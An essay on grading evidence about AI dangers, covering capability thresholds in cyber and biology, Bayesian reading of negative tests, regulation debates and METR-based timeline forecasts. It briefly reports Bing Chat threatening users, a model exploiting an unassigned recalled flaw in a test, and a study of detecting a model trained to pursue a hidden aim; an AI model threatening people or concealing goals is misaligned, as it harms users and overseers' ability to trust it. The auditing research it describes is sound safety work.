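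Some harms are too rare for available tests to rule out. If a model did something catastrophic once in ten million conversations, testers would need about 30 million conversations without a failure to be reasonably sure that the rate was no higher. Much shorter records can still persuade people. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, give the example of the space shuttle Challenger. Its nine successful launches before the 1986 disaster helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings. By the same reasoning as above, nine flights without a failure leave open a failure rate as high as 28%.

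Some systems do not exist yet, so any claim about them is a forecast.

Some tests are also too easy. When every recent model passes, a pass no longer distinguishes a dangerous model from a harmless one, though a fail would still be informative. This is the only obstacle that can be removed fairly quickly, by building harder tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) retires two older hacking tests that had become too easy and replaces them with harder ones.

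### What "we cannot rule out" means

Companies often write "we cannot rule out" when a test is missing or inconclusive. The phrase means that the company's evidence is too weak to support the claim that the model lacks some ability. It does not mean that the model has or probably has the ability, and it does not indicate how likely the company thinks this is.

Evaluators may write that they "cannot rule out" an ability because the model did so well on related tests that the ability is a real possibility, because the tests gave a mixed result, or because nobody has run a test that could settle the question. A grader can separate these cases by grading two opposite claims, "the model has the ability" and "the model lacks the ability". Both can be graded Low at once, and "cannot rule out" describes only the evidence for the second.

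It also helps to ask what test result would have ruled out the ability. If the company can't name one, it would have used the phrase whatever the results were, so the phrase gives readers no information about the model.

### How OpenAI's wording on GPT-6 Astra changed

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous abilities, has a top level called Critical. In cybersecurity, a model reaches it by meeting either of two conditions:

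- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws, of every severity, in many well-defended critical systems without human help.
- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when somebody gives it only a goal.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that Astra was at this level. It cited strong results from a few days of preliminary testing and expert assessments. By 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described "preliminary evidence" that Astra "may meet" the threshold, which is a weak positive claim rather than an inability to rule it out. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) said the company now believed Astra met the threshold, making it the first model to do so.

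By September, OpenAI had gathered more evidence, and what it described was much more specific. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. That score is weaker evidence than it seems, because Astra's training data may have included descriptions of those flaws. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and got in by using a different published one that it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a new set of 20 serious flaws that had become public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did far better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

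OpenAI's experts also had Astra attack a real browser and a real operating system. They supervised it for safety but could not give it ideas. Astra broke through the browser's defences after 29 hours, but the copy it attacked turned out to lack some of the protections in the public version. Adapting the attack to the public version took another 12 hours. Astra broke through the operating system's defences in less than 12 hours.

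These results are good evidence that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws by itself. But the threshold requires attacks on "many" well-defended systems, and OpenAI describes attacks on two. In tests by the security company Irregular, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Irregular may have used a smaller budget or a stricter definition of "hardened", and one success is stronger evidence about a model's ability than several failures.

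A grader who had OpenAI's records might give a Moderate rating to the claim that Astra meets the threshold. OpenAI has not named the browser or the operating system because their makers may not have fixed the flaws, so outsiders have only a summary. That supports a Low rating at most. The August announcement contained no results, so it was a bare assertion, and the public evidence at that time rates Very low.

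### Precautionary ratings in biology

OpenAI has acted on unsettled evidence for longer in biology. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks, as High in biology and chemistry. High means that a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known severe threat. OpenAI said at the time that it had no definitive evidence that the system could do this and was taking a precaution.

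More than a year later, Astra's High rating is also precautionary. It depends mainly on four tests of laboratory knowledge. Because Astra refuses some of the questions, OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as a success.

| Test | Threshold, from experts' scores | Astra | Astra, with refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving problems in virology experiments | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
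| Finding errors in published procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge that is rarely written down | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Finding errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counts three of the four tests as above the threshold. But Astra passes the hands-on test only if its refusals count as successes, and OpenAI suspects that this test and the one on unpublished procedures have become too easy. That leaves one clear pass and one clear fail. OpenAI says laboratory studies with people may change its conclusion. The High rating is best read as a decision to keep the safeguards on, rather than a finding that Astra can help a novice.

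In May 2025, Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make weapons, roughly the danger that its rules now call CB-1. In 2026, it judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 falls short of the threshold for CB-2, which concerns new kinds of chemical and biological weapons.

A denial needs better evidence than a precaution, because wrongly denying a danger can do more harm than wrongly assuming one. If Astra's High rating is wrong, some biologists will face needless refusals. If Anthropic's denial about CB-2 is wrong, a dangerous model may have weaker safeguards than it needs. OpenAI made a similar denial when it concluded that it did not need to treat Astra as Critical in biology, after the model fell short on all four of the company's tests for that level.

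### How much a negative result is worth

The value of a negative result depends on how often the test catches models that have the ability. Suppose that before the test there is a 10% chance that a model has it, and that the test wrongly flags 5% of models without it. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 have the ability and 900 don't.

| | Test that detects the ability 60% of the time | Test that detects it 20% of the time |
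|---|---|---|
| Models with the ability that get a negative result | 40 | 80 |
| Models without it that get a negative result | 855 | 855 |
| Chance of having the ability after a negative result | 40 in 895, or 4.5% | 80 in 935, or 8.6% |

This is Bayes' rule. In general, for a prior probability p, a detection rate s and a false-positive rate f:

P(ability | negative) = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

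A negative result from the better test roughly halves the probability, while one from the weaker test hardly changes it. Three negative results from the better test would lower the probability to about 0.8%, but only if the tests fail independently. If poor prompts caused the first miss, they'll probably cause the next two.

The prior matters just as much. Someone who began at 50% would still be at about 30% after a negative result from the better test, so two people can read the same result correctly and still disagree about whether the model is safe.

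The rule also shows why passing an easy test is weak evidence. If every model with the ability passes, and so do 90% of those without it, a pass raises the probability that a model has the ability only from 10% to 11%.

OpenAI's account of its four Critical tests in biology gives no detection rate, which is how often a test catches models that have the ability it tests for. Probably nobody knows the rate, because measuring it requires models that are known to have the ability. A grader can try several plausible rates and see whether the conclusion changes. If it does, the negative result hasn't settled the claim.

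### Substitutes for the missing test

When nobody can run the decisive test, graders have to use less direct evidence. The deductions below use GRADE's levels, but nobody has tested this adaptation for AI claims.

| Substitute | Usual rating | When it deserves better or worse |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy task | Down two levels | Down only one if nobody could do the real task without the skill in the proxy |
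| Model with a planted flaw | Down two levels | Down only one if the planted flaw closely resembles the one in the claim |
| Analogy with an earlier model or another technology | Down two levels | Down three if the mechanism may differ |
| Structured expert judgement | Low | Very low if nobody has checked the experts' earlier estimates |

OpenAI's Critical tests in biology are all proxies. In one, Astra had to predict how well three newly studied bat coronaviruses would enter the cells of various mammals. The correct answers came from an unpublished experiment with altered viruses that could not reproduce, so the test created very little danger. Astra's best score was 0.45, below the threshold of 0.75. In another test, Astra had to predict how small changes would affect a human protein, and it scored 0.40, below the threshold of 0.60. OpenAI argues that this second task is more constrained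 than designing something new, so a low score may indicate that the more dangerous ability is limited too.

That argument works if a weapon-maker would need the skill, but it is weaker if they could get the same result by trial and error or with specialised software. A high score would also prove fairly little, since a model that can do the easier task may not be able to do the harder one.

The thresholds are also uncertain. OpenAI admits that they are difficult to set, and it based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. On a fourth proxy, which concerns the shells of viruses used in gene therapy, Astra scored 0.53 against a threshold of 0.60. A slightly different panel might have set the threshold below Astra's score.

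OpenAI has just retired two older proxies, both of which had faults. One asked which of five proteins would bind to a target. Astra wasn't told how many would, but some early versions inferred from a label containing "single_true" that only one would. Astra scored 0% on this test. Picking one protein at random would have been right 20% of the time, so the score may reflect how Astra answered more than its ability to predict binding. The other proxy scored Astra's DNA designs using another AI model's predictions instead of experiments. A high score might have meant only that Astra had learned to imitate that model's mistakes.

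Researchers can measure how often a test detects a particular fault by training models to have that fault and then running the test on them. In 2025, for example, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to discover it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which had no access to the model's internal workings or training data, did not.

Finding planted flaws in three out of four exercises gives a detection rate of 75%, but the exact 95% interval runs from about 19% to 99%. With a 10% prior probability of a flaw and a 5% false-positive rate, the probability of a flaw after a negative result could be anywhere from 0.1% to 8.6%. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than ones that arise by accident, which would make the true detection rate lower. Many more exercises with different kinds of flaw would help with both problems.

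A developer might argue by analogy that a new model is safe because the previous one was similar and did no harm. This argument fails when models improve suddenly. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded at one of 22 challenges that involve breaking into software like that in OpenAI's own systems, while Astra succeeded at ten. Anyone who judged Astra by Sol's record would have badly underestimated it. Analogies are more reliable when somebody can explain why the two cases should be alike.

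In **structured expert judgement**, the organisers ask precise questions, collect the answers separately and have each expert give a range. The mathematician Roger Cooke's method adds questions whose answers the organisers already know, and gives more weight to experts who do well on them. This check matters for AI because experts can be far off. In the novice trial, specialists and forecasters predicted about five times as many successes among the people with AI help as there were.

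Combining several substitutes helps if they have different weaknesses. If a panel of experts bases its answers on a proxy task, those answers and the task's results are closer to one piece of evidence than two.

### The evidence dilemma

Governments face the same gaps when they decide whether to regulate. Bengio and colleagues call this choice a dilemma because acting too early may entrench measures that do not work or even do harm, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society vulnerable. The dilemma is worst for the claims with the lowest grades, such as those about dangers that depend on future abilities. The evidence for these dangers consists of modelling, controlled laboratory studies and theory, whereas the evidence for harms from AI-generated media is robust.

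In July 2026 a scientific panel of 40 experts convened by the United Nations gave a similar warning. According to the UN's summary (2026), clear evidence may arrive only when acting on it would no longer help. *AI explained*, from the UN's regional information centre (UNRIC), gives a different reason, that the technology may have moved on by then.

A government has to act before the evidence is complete if the harm would be irreversible, and it needs rules it can revise quickly if the evidence will soon be out of date. The panel's agreement with the report by Bengio and colleagues is not independent confirmation, because Yoshua Bengio chaired that report and also co-chairs the panel.

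Sometimes researchers can't repeat a study that worked before. A post on the blog Planned Obsolescence describes a randomised trial by METR in which AI tools from early 2025 seemed to make programmers slightly slower. When researchers tried the same design with tools from late 2025, it no longer worked, because participants who did not want to risk doing their normal tasks without AI dropped out or changed what they worked on.

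### How much evidence should regulation need?

Casper and colleagues quote several people who conclude that governments should hold back until the evidence improves. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton argue that estimates of the risk from human-level AI are not meaningful, because there is no past data to calibrate them. The investor Martin Casado would make new rules only once people understand the marginal risk, which is the danger that AI adds to that of existing computer systems. Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors wrote in 2024 that the risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt highly committal policies. These concerns are reasonable, because disasters are easy to imagine and a rule based on an imagined one can do damage.

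Casper and colleagues reply that the existing evidence is biased, so a high standard of evidence will lead people to systematically neglect certain risks. Companies disclose selectively, and Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing Chat assistant had threatened users in 2023. Lawyers also commonly advise companies not to write down dangers that their engineers notice, because the documents could be used against them in court. A company may therefore have no record of internal concerns because it followed this advice.

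The tobacco and fossil-fuel industries used calls for more research to delay regulation. This shows that people can abuse the demand for evidence, but not that everyone who makes it does so.

Casper and colleagues' main proposal is to treat two kinds of regulation differently. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process regulation limits how they do it, like a requirement to print nutrition facts. A lack of evidence can be a good reason to postpone substantive regulation, but it is a reason to adopt process regulation, which produces the missing evidence. The paper lists 15 measures, including registration of the most advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

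The obvious objections are that such rules would burden developers and lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues answer the first by saying that leading companies have already promised to do much of what the rules would require. This is less convincing for smaller companies that have promised nothing, and the paper does not estimate what compliance would cost them. They answer the second objection convincingly, by saying that if stricter rules followed, it would be because the new information had persuaded people.

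The two sides agree on more than one would expect from their slogans. Supporters of evidence-based policy also want testing before release, more disclosure, legal protection for outside researchers and better records of harm. They also favour defences that are useful whether or not AI makes the danger worse, such as checks by the companies that sell biological materials. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether to restrict models now because of severe harms that nobody has demonstrated.

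Planned Obsolescence argues that scientific standards can exclude real evidence, much as courts exclude rumours about where a suspect was even though a rumour can be some evidence of guilt. Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming from human carbon dioxide emissions in 1896, but scientists took roughly another 80 years to reach a consensus. The post mostly defends these standards, because people are biased and it is easier to check whether they followed a procedure than whether they are honest. It predicts that looser standards would be more likely to bring vaccine bans than thoughtful AI regulation. But it warns that the same caution could be fatal with AI, because the technology changes much faster than scientists can study it.

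Grading partly solves the problem because it includes weak evidence and labels it as weak. A theoretical argument that a court would exclude can be recorded with a grade of Very low. This works only if readers remember that the grade describes the strength of the evidence, and that the danger may still be likely.

### When to act on weak evidence

Deciding whether to use a safeguard requires a threshold for action as well as a grade. If a safeguard costs C and would prevent a harm of size H, it is worth using when the probability of that harm is above C/H.

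Suppose the harm is 100 units and the safeguard costs 6, so the threshold is 6%, and suppose a model with the ability is certain to cause the harm. After a negative result from the test that detects the ability 60% of the time, the probability that the model has the ability is 4.5%, and the company can reasonably drop the safeguard. With the test that detects it 20% of the time, the probability is 8.6%, and the company should keep the safeguard. If the safeguard cost only 1 unit, it would be worth keeping in both cases, so the choice of test would not affect the decision.

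A low grade means that new evidence could easily change the probability. That favours steps that cause little disruption and are easy to undo while better tests are under way. OpenAI did roughly this in August. When it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level, it was already pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and had begun to monitor every use of the model as an agent. It could have reversed both steps if the later tests had indicated a lower level.

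In *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) suggests seriously considering the precautionary principle for the most dangerous risk levels until better tests exist. Developers would then have to show that a model is safe, and would apply strict safeguards even when its estimated risk is below the usual threshold. She worries most about false negatives, where a company wrongly assigns a dangerous model to a lower risk level.

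Caution can also do harm. OpenAI expects Astra's safeguards to slow some legitimate security work, which could leave flaws unfixed for attackers to find. A rule against any step that might cause severe harm could forbid both releasing such a model and withholding it, so someone still has to compare the possible harms of each.

The company should set the threshold before it sees the results, since it will be tempted to change it afterwards. An agreement such as "if we cannot rule out this ability, we will add these safeguards" also lets people who disagree about the danger agree on what to do if it appears. OpenAI first published its framework in December 2023, well before its models approached these levels, so in August 2026 it had a plan to follow, although it could have changed the plan because it writes its own framework.

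## Grading forecasts

Nobody can check a forecast against a future event, so a grader has to rate the reasoning behind it. People made many forecasts in November 2026, after METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes several of them. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, now expects an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster, in 2027 "after all". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, said some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. Mother Jones reports that even most people who worry about such outcomes think they are more likely to be a few years away than a few months.

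### Taking a forecast apart

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, writes that he would be surprised if developers did nothing to slow down and still had nothing close to a fully automated AI researcher by the end of 2028. An argument for a forecast like his could have these parts:

| Part | Example | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Measured trend | Models have been completing longer and longer test tasks, at a steady rate of doubling. | Observation, plus a fitted curve |
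| Continuation | The rate will hold until 2028. | Assumption |
| Link | A model that completes long enough test tasks can also do the work of a research laboratory. | Inference |
| Condition | Nobody slows development down. | Neither asserted nor denied |

The trend behind a forecast usually has the best evidence, and the link between the trend and the predicted outcome often gets the least attention. *Tracking difficulty with feature portfolios* restates the usual reasoning. A forecaster picks one attribute that every task has, such as how long a person needs for it, tracks how success changes with that attribute over time, and extrapolates to the date when models can complete every task that AI research involves. This works only if the sampled tasks represent all the kinds of work in AI research. If some kinds were left out, the date applies only to the kinds that were sampled.

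### From 16 hours to a working month

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026, with a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours of human working time. Suppose somebody wants to know when a model will reach 167 hours, or about a working month. With a doubling time of D days, the wait is:

D × log₂(167/16) ≈ 3.4 × D

In January METR (2026) estimated doubling times of 89 days from models since 2024, 131 days from models since 2023, and 196.5 days from the whole series since 2019. METR's 95% interval for the starting value runs from 8.5 to 55 hours. Counting from 8 May gives these dates:

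| Starting value | Doubling every 89 days | Every 131 days | Every 196.5 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 hours | Late May 2027 | Late November 2027 | Late August 2028 |
| 16 hours | Early March 2027 | Late July 2027 | Early March 2028 |
| 55 hours | Late September 2026 | Early December 2026 | Mid-March 2027 |

The dates span 23 months, although every one of them assumes that the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate.

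METR published a newer estimate, based on a suite with longer tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If a work week is 40 hours, the horizon must double 2.1 more times to reach a working month. At that rate, counting from Astra's release in early September, it would do so in mid-April 2027.

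Going from 16 hours in May to 40 in September would mean doubling about every 89 days, which would support the fastest of the January rates, but the 16 hours was a minimum. If the true figure for Mythos Preview was 30 hours, the doubling time would be more than nine months. METR also changed the tasks between the two measurements. Timothy Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, makes a similar point about Claude Opus 4.6. Its horizon was twice that of the previous leader, but the interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, so the jump may have been real or a statistical artefact.

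The arithmetic also depends on a success rate of 50%, which is too low for a lot of work. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. That gap is 3.4 doublings, the same as between 16 hours and 167 hours. Mythos Preview's horizon at 80% was about 4 hours. Starting from that figure, the three doubling times give dates between late August 2027 and late March 2029.

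The human times are uncertain too. In January, METR had measured them for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. Faisal reports that most times in the new suite are also estimates. If METR overestimates the time for every long task by a factor of two, the forecast date moves by one doubling time. If its overestimates are largest for the longest tasks, the estimated growth rate is wrong as well.

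### Reasons to expect the trend to continue or stop

METR fits an exponential curve because it matched the results up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. METR rejects an S-shaped curve, which would level off, because it has seen no sign of a slowdown. But it also explains that the early part of an S-shaped curve looks exponential, so tiny differences in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling. The past results therefore can't rule out a slowdown next year, and a grader has to ask what has been causing the growth.

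*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January update, puts the growth at about 10 times a year, compared with about 3 times before 2024. It predicts that growth will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on computing power. On this view, part of the recent growth is a one-off gain from spending more on a stage of training that used to be cheap. The slowdown had apparently not started by November, since doubling every 3.6 months is still growth of 10 times a year.

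Researchers also disagree about the cause of the speed-up at Anthropic. According to Infobae, METR is sure that faster growth in computing power did not cause it, and credits most of it to AI. Two economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. The cause matters for any forecast because the trend could get steeper if AI is speeding up AI research, but should weaken when budgets grow more slowly if spending is the cause. METR's outlook for the next twelve months is a weak guide because its understanding of possible obstacles changed several times during the study.

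### From test tasks to real work

Internal company data now make it possible to check the link between METR's tasks and real research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks by themselves. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

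Applying METR's curve to the middle of each of these ranges, with its steepness β set to 1, gives a rough 50% time horizon of a little under an hour in March and between two and a half and three hours in October. This horizon grew nearly as fast as METR's, but from a much lower level. If it doubled every 3.6 months from 2.75 hours in October, it would reach a working month in about July 2028, some 15 months later than the date from METR's tasks.

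Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks the gap is wider and growing. He estimates that the 80%-success horizon on real tasks is about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Horizons predicted from a general index of benchmark scores are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which would delay a forecast by a year and a half if both horizons grew at the same rate. Naam finds that the horizon on real tasks grew far more slowly than the predicted one between June and October. If so, the delay gets longer every month.

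"AI research" is also too broad to have a single horizon. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. METR found similarly uneven results when it added tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. But Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, while every model a year earlier was clearly below it. METR has too few such tasks for anyone to fit much of a trend to them.

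For the claim that AI will automate AI research by 2028, I would rate the evidence for the measured trend Moderate, for its continuation Low, and for its link to real research Very low. The weakest-link rule therefore makes the forecast Very low too. More data like OpenAI's could change that rating, but better measurements of the time horizon would not.

### Would anyone know if it came true?

A forecast that nobody could mark wrong shouldn't get a grade. Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, told an audience there was "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or somebody would overthrow the government. The deadline is clear, but "reasonable chance" could mean 5% or 40%. If neither happens by May 2027, he can fairly say he never called it likely.

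Forecasters who name the same year may also have different events in mind. Some mean an AI that fully automates AI research, and others mean one that can do any task on a computer. *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation* objects to the definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) on the forecasting website Metaculus because a system without general intelligence could arguably pass its tests. If that's right, when Metaculus's date moves, forecasters have changed their minds about when AI will pass those tests, but not necessarily about when AGI will arrive.

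Agreement between methods is evidence only if the methods could have disagreed. METR's horizons and Epoch's index of benchmark scores both show progress speeding up in 2024, but *General capability* suggests that they may share a measurement artefact, since people choose benchmarks to suit the models available at the time. A horizon predicted from Epoch's index isn't an independent check either, because forecasters worked out the conversion from models that METR had already measured.

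### Scoring a forecaster

The usual way to score a set of probabilities is the Brier score. Each event counts as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't, and the score is the average squared difference between the probability p and the outcome o:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ(p − o)²

A perfect forecaster gets 0, and somebody who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25. Besides calibration (events rated at 80% should happen about 80% of the time), the score rewards telling likely events from unlikely ones. Suppose three people forecast the same ten events, and five of them happen:

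| | Forecasts | Brier score | Well calibrated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clara | 50% for all ten | 0.25 | Yes |
| David | 80% for five events, four of which happen, and 20% for the other five, one of which happens | 0.16 | Yes |
| Eva | 100% where David says 80%, and 0% where he says 20% | 0.20 | No |

Eight of David's forecasts are off by 0.2 and add 0.04 each, and two are off by 0.8 and add 0.64 each, for a total of 1.6 over ten events. Clara is as well calibrated as David but can't tell which events will happen. Eva can tell which events will happen as well as David can, but her score is worse because she is certain even when she is wrong.

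In practice, ten events would be too few to tell these three apart with any confidence. Scores can be compared only when they come from the same questions, because everyone does well on easy ones.

### What the records show

Many AI forecasts are ranges, and a range from the 20th to the 80th percentile should contain the right answer 60% of the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) revisits such a forecast. On 14 January, when the longest time horizon METR had measured was about five hours, Cotra predicted 24 hours for the end of 2026, with a range from 15 to 40. By early March the best model was already at about 12 hours, and she judged her forecast much too conservative. The November figure of about a work week is at the top of her range, with a month of the year left, though the comparison is loose because METR's new suite is not the one she was forecasting. A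 result above the 80th percentile should happen one time in five, so a single one would not be a serious failure. The "again" in her title is more worrying, because repeated errors in the same direction suggest a bias.

Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives another example. RSI is recursive self-improvement, where AI systems build better AI systems. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 this year. That is well below METR's estimate of about 2 for Anthropic, but METR thinks the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, so Greenblatt may have been only slightly too low.

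It is better to grade each prediction in *AI 2027* separately, because some have held up better than others. In August 2025, commenters on tdo's *tdko's Shortform* (2025) pointed out that the curve in *AI 2027* had the 80% horizon reaching four hours by the end of that year, when GPT-5 was at 25 minutes. Mythos Preview reached four hours a few months late. The scenario also predicted a score of 85% on a software benchmark by the end of August 2025, when the best model scored about 75%. On the speed of AI research, however, Mowshowitz considers METR's findings at Anthropic several months ahead of the scenario. Naam calculates that the scenario overstates the length of real tasks that AI can do by a factor of more than 100.

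These errors go in both directions. Cotra's and Greenblatt's forecasts about benchmarks and research speed were too low, but specialists' predictions for the novice laboratory trial were about five times too high. People may be underestimating how fast test scores rise while overestimating how much those gains help in practice. A few cases can't establish this, but they are a reason to judge forecasters by their record on the same kind of question.

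### How conditions disappear

Many forecasts hold only under a condition, and people often leave out the condition when they quote the forecast. Suppose experts in a survey give a 70% chance that AGI will arrive before 2100. Asked for a date on the assumption that it does, they give a median answer of 2050. If a newspaper then reports that experts expect AGI by 2050, it has left out the assumption that AGI arrives before 2100.

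The experts gave a 50% chance that AGI will arrive by 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. They put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 70%, so their overall chance for 2050 is 0.7 × 0.5, or 35%. Their overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches about 71%, because 0.7 × 0.71 is about 0.5, and a grader would need that date, which is later than 2050. If the experts had given only a 40% chance of AGI before 2100, their overall chance would not reach 50% this century, but the median that newspapers quote could still be 2050.

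Mowshowitz's forecast for 2028 is also conditional on developers doing nothing to slow down. If governments or companies slow development and no automated researcher exists by the end of 2028, his forecast will be neither right nor wrong, and a grader should leave it out of his score. But someone who wants to know what will happen also needs the probability of a slowdown, which is a separate forecast about politics.

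### Are timeline models evidence at all?

*Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation* argues that models like those behind *AI 2027* have almost no value as evidence. It compares them to city politicians' budgets for a new railway, where each side adjusts the passenger numbers until the spreadsheet supports its view. The models depend on many assumptions based on intuition, and putting a guess into a formula doesn't make it better. The post's other main complaint is that people treat evidence for one thing as evidence for another, such as progress in coding as evidence of progress everywhere.

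Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, also argues that the data are poor because the tasks are unrealistic and the human times come from a very small and biased sample. He concludes that the benchmark is almost no evidence of whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, adds that the graph doesn't show how the improvements came about. He thinks many came from tools such as code interpreters, which may not help in other fields.

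A commenter on the first post accepts that forecasters have often overestimated how reliable their methods are, but argues that they still have some evidence. Medical researchers, the commenter points out, learn from mice even though mice are imperfect stand-ins for patients. The commenter adds that doing nothing is also a decision for governments, and the evidence for it may be no better. The post's author replies that money spent on AI risks could instead go to causes with well-tested benefits.

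I think the commenter is right that weak evidence still counts, and that the critics are right about how weak it is. A trend over six or seven years makes some futures less likely, even if it doesn't show which one will happen. When METR first published the trend in 2025, Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argued that it was evidence against the most aggressive forecasts, though it didn't show that AGI was five years away. The railway comparison is a fair criticism of models whose inputs nobody can check. Forecasters can fix this by publishing their models so that people can change the inputs and see how far the date moves.

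### A probability with low confidence

A forecast should get a probability if the event is clear enough to check and somebody has to make a decision that depends on it. Confidence in that probability should be low if reasonable changes to the assumptions move it a long way, or if nobody has a good record on similar questions. Compare two forecasts for the end of 2027:

1. METR will report a 50% horizon of at least 167 hours for some model.
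2. Some model will complete half of the month-long research projects that OpenAI's staff give it.

A horizon of 40 hours in September 2026 would reach 167 hours by mid-October 2027 even at the slowest of METR's January rates. A grader might therefore give the first forecast 75%, with moderate confidence, leaving room for a slowdown or for METR running out of long enough tasks. The second forecast would require the horizon on real tasks to double about every two and a half months, faster than any of the rates above. A grader might give it 10%, but with low confidence, because the starting value comes from a rough calculation and a real feedback loop in AI research would break the trend.

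The forecast "Superintelligence will arrive in 2027" shouldn't get a number until the forecaster says what would count as superintelligence. Until then, it is more useful to record the forecaster's reasons and what they expect to see first.

Many forecasters brought their dates forward in November because of a single METR report, and Mowshowitz complains that they should have done so months earlier. He also writes that a plan is bad if it works only when superintelligence arrives in 2027, or only when it doesn't, and this advice applies regardless of who was right about the dates.

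## Recording the grade and revising it

A forecast marked "75%, with moderate confidence" contains two ratings, and readers can use them only if they know what each refers to. Climate scientists and intelligence analysts have official tables that define the terms for such ratings. The tables are inconsistent with each other and many readers misread the words in them, but using them is still better than letting each writer choose words by intuition.

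### How climate scientists rate a finding

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body, assesses climate research for governments. It rates the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency. It also rates agreement about the finding as low, medium or high. These two ratings guide its choice of one of five confidence levels: very low, low, medium, high or very high.

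No formula turns the ratings for evidence and agreement into a confidence level. Robust evidence with high agreement belongs at the top and limited evidence with low agreement at the bottom, but the authors have to decide the cases in between as a group. They can express some confidence on limited evidence if the few existing studies agree. That would be risky for claims about AI, because five studies that use the same faulty benchmark will probably agree with each other.

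Likelihood has a separate scale, on which each term stands for a range of percentages. Authors use it when a statistical analysis or a formal survey of experts gives them numbers. The IPCC's guidance says a confidence level is not a probability, so "medium confidence" does not mean 50%.

The system took a long time to develop. *Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter in a critical study of the IPCC edited by Kari De Pryck and Mike Hulme, recounts that only one of the IPCC's working groups used such language in the first assessment. The groups all adopted one approach only after an outside review criticised the differences between them. The guidance also asks for a "traceable account" of each rating, so that readers can follow it from the summary back to the chapter that justifies it. AI developers could copy this practice without adopting the rest of the system.

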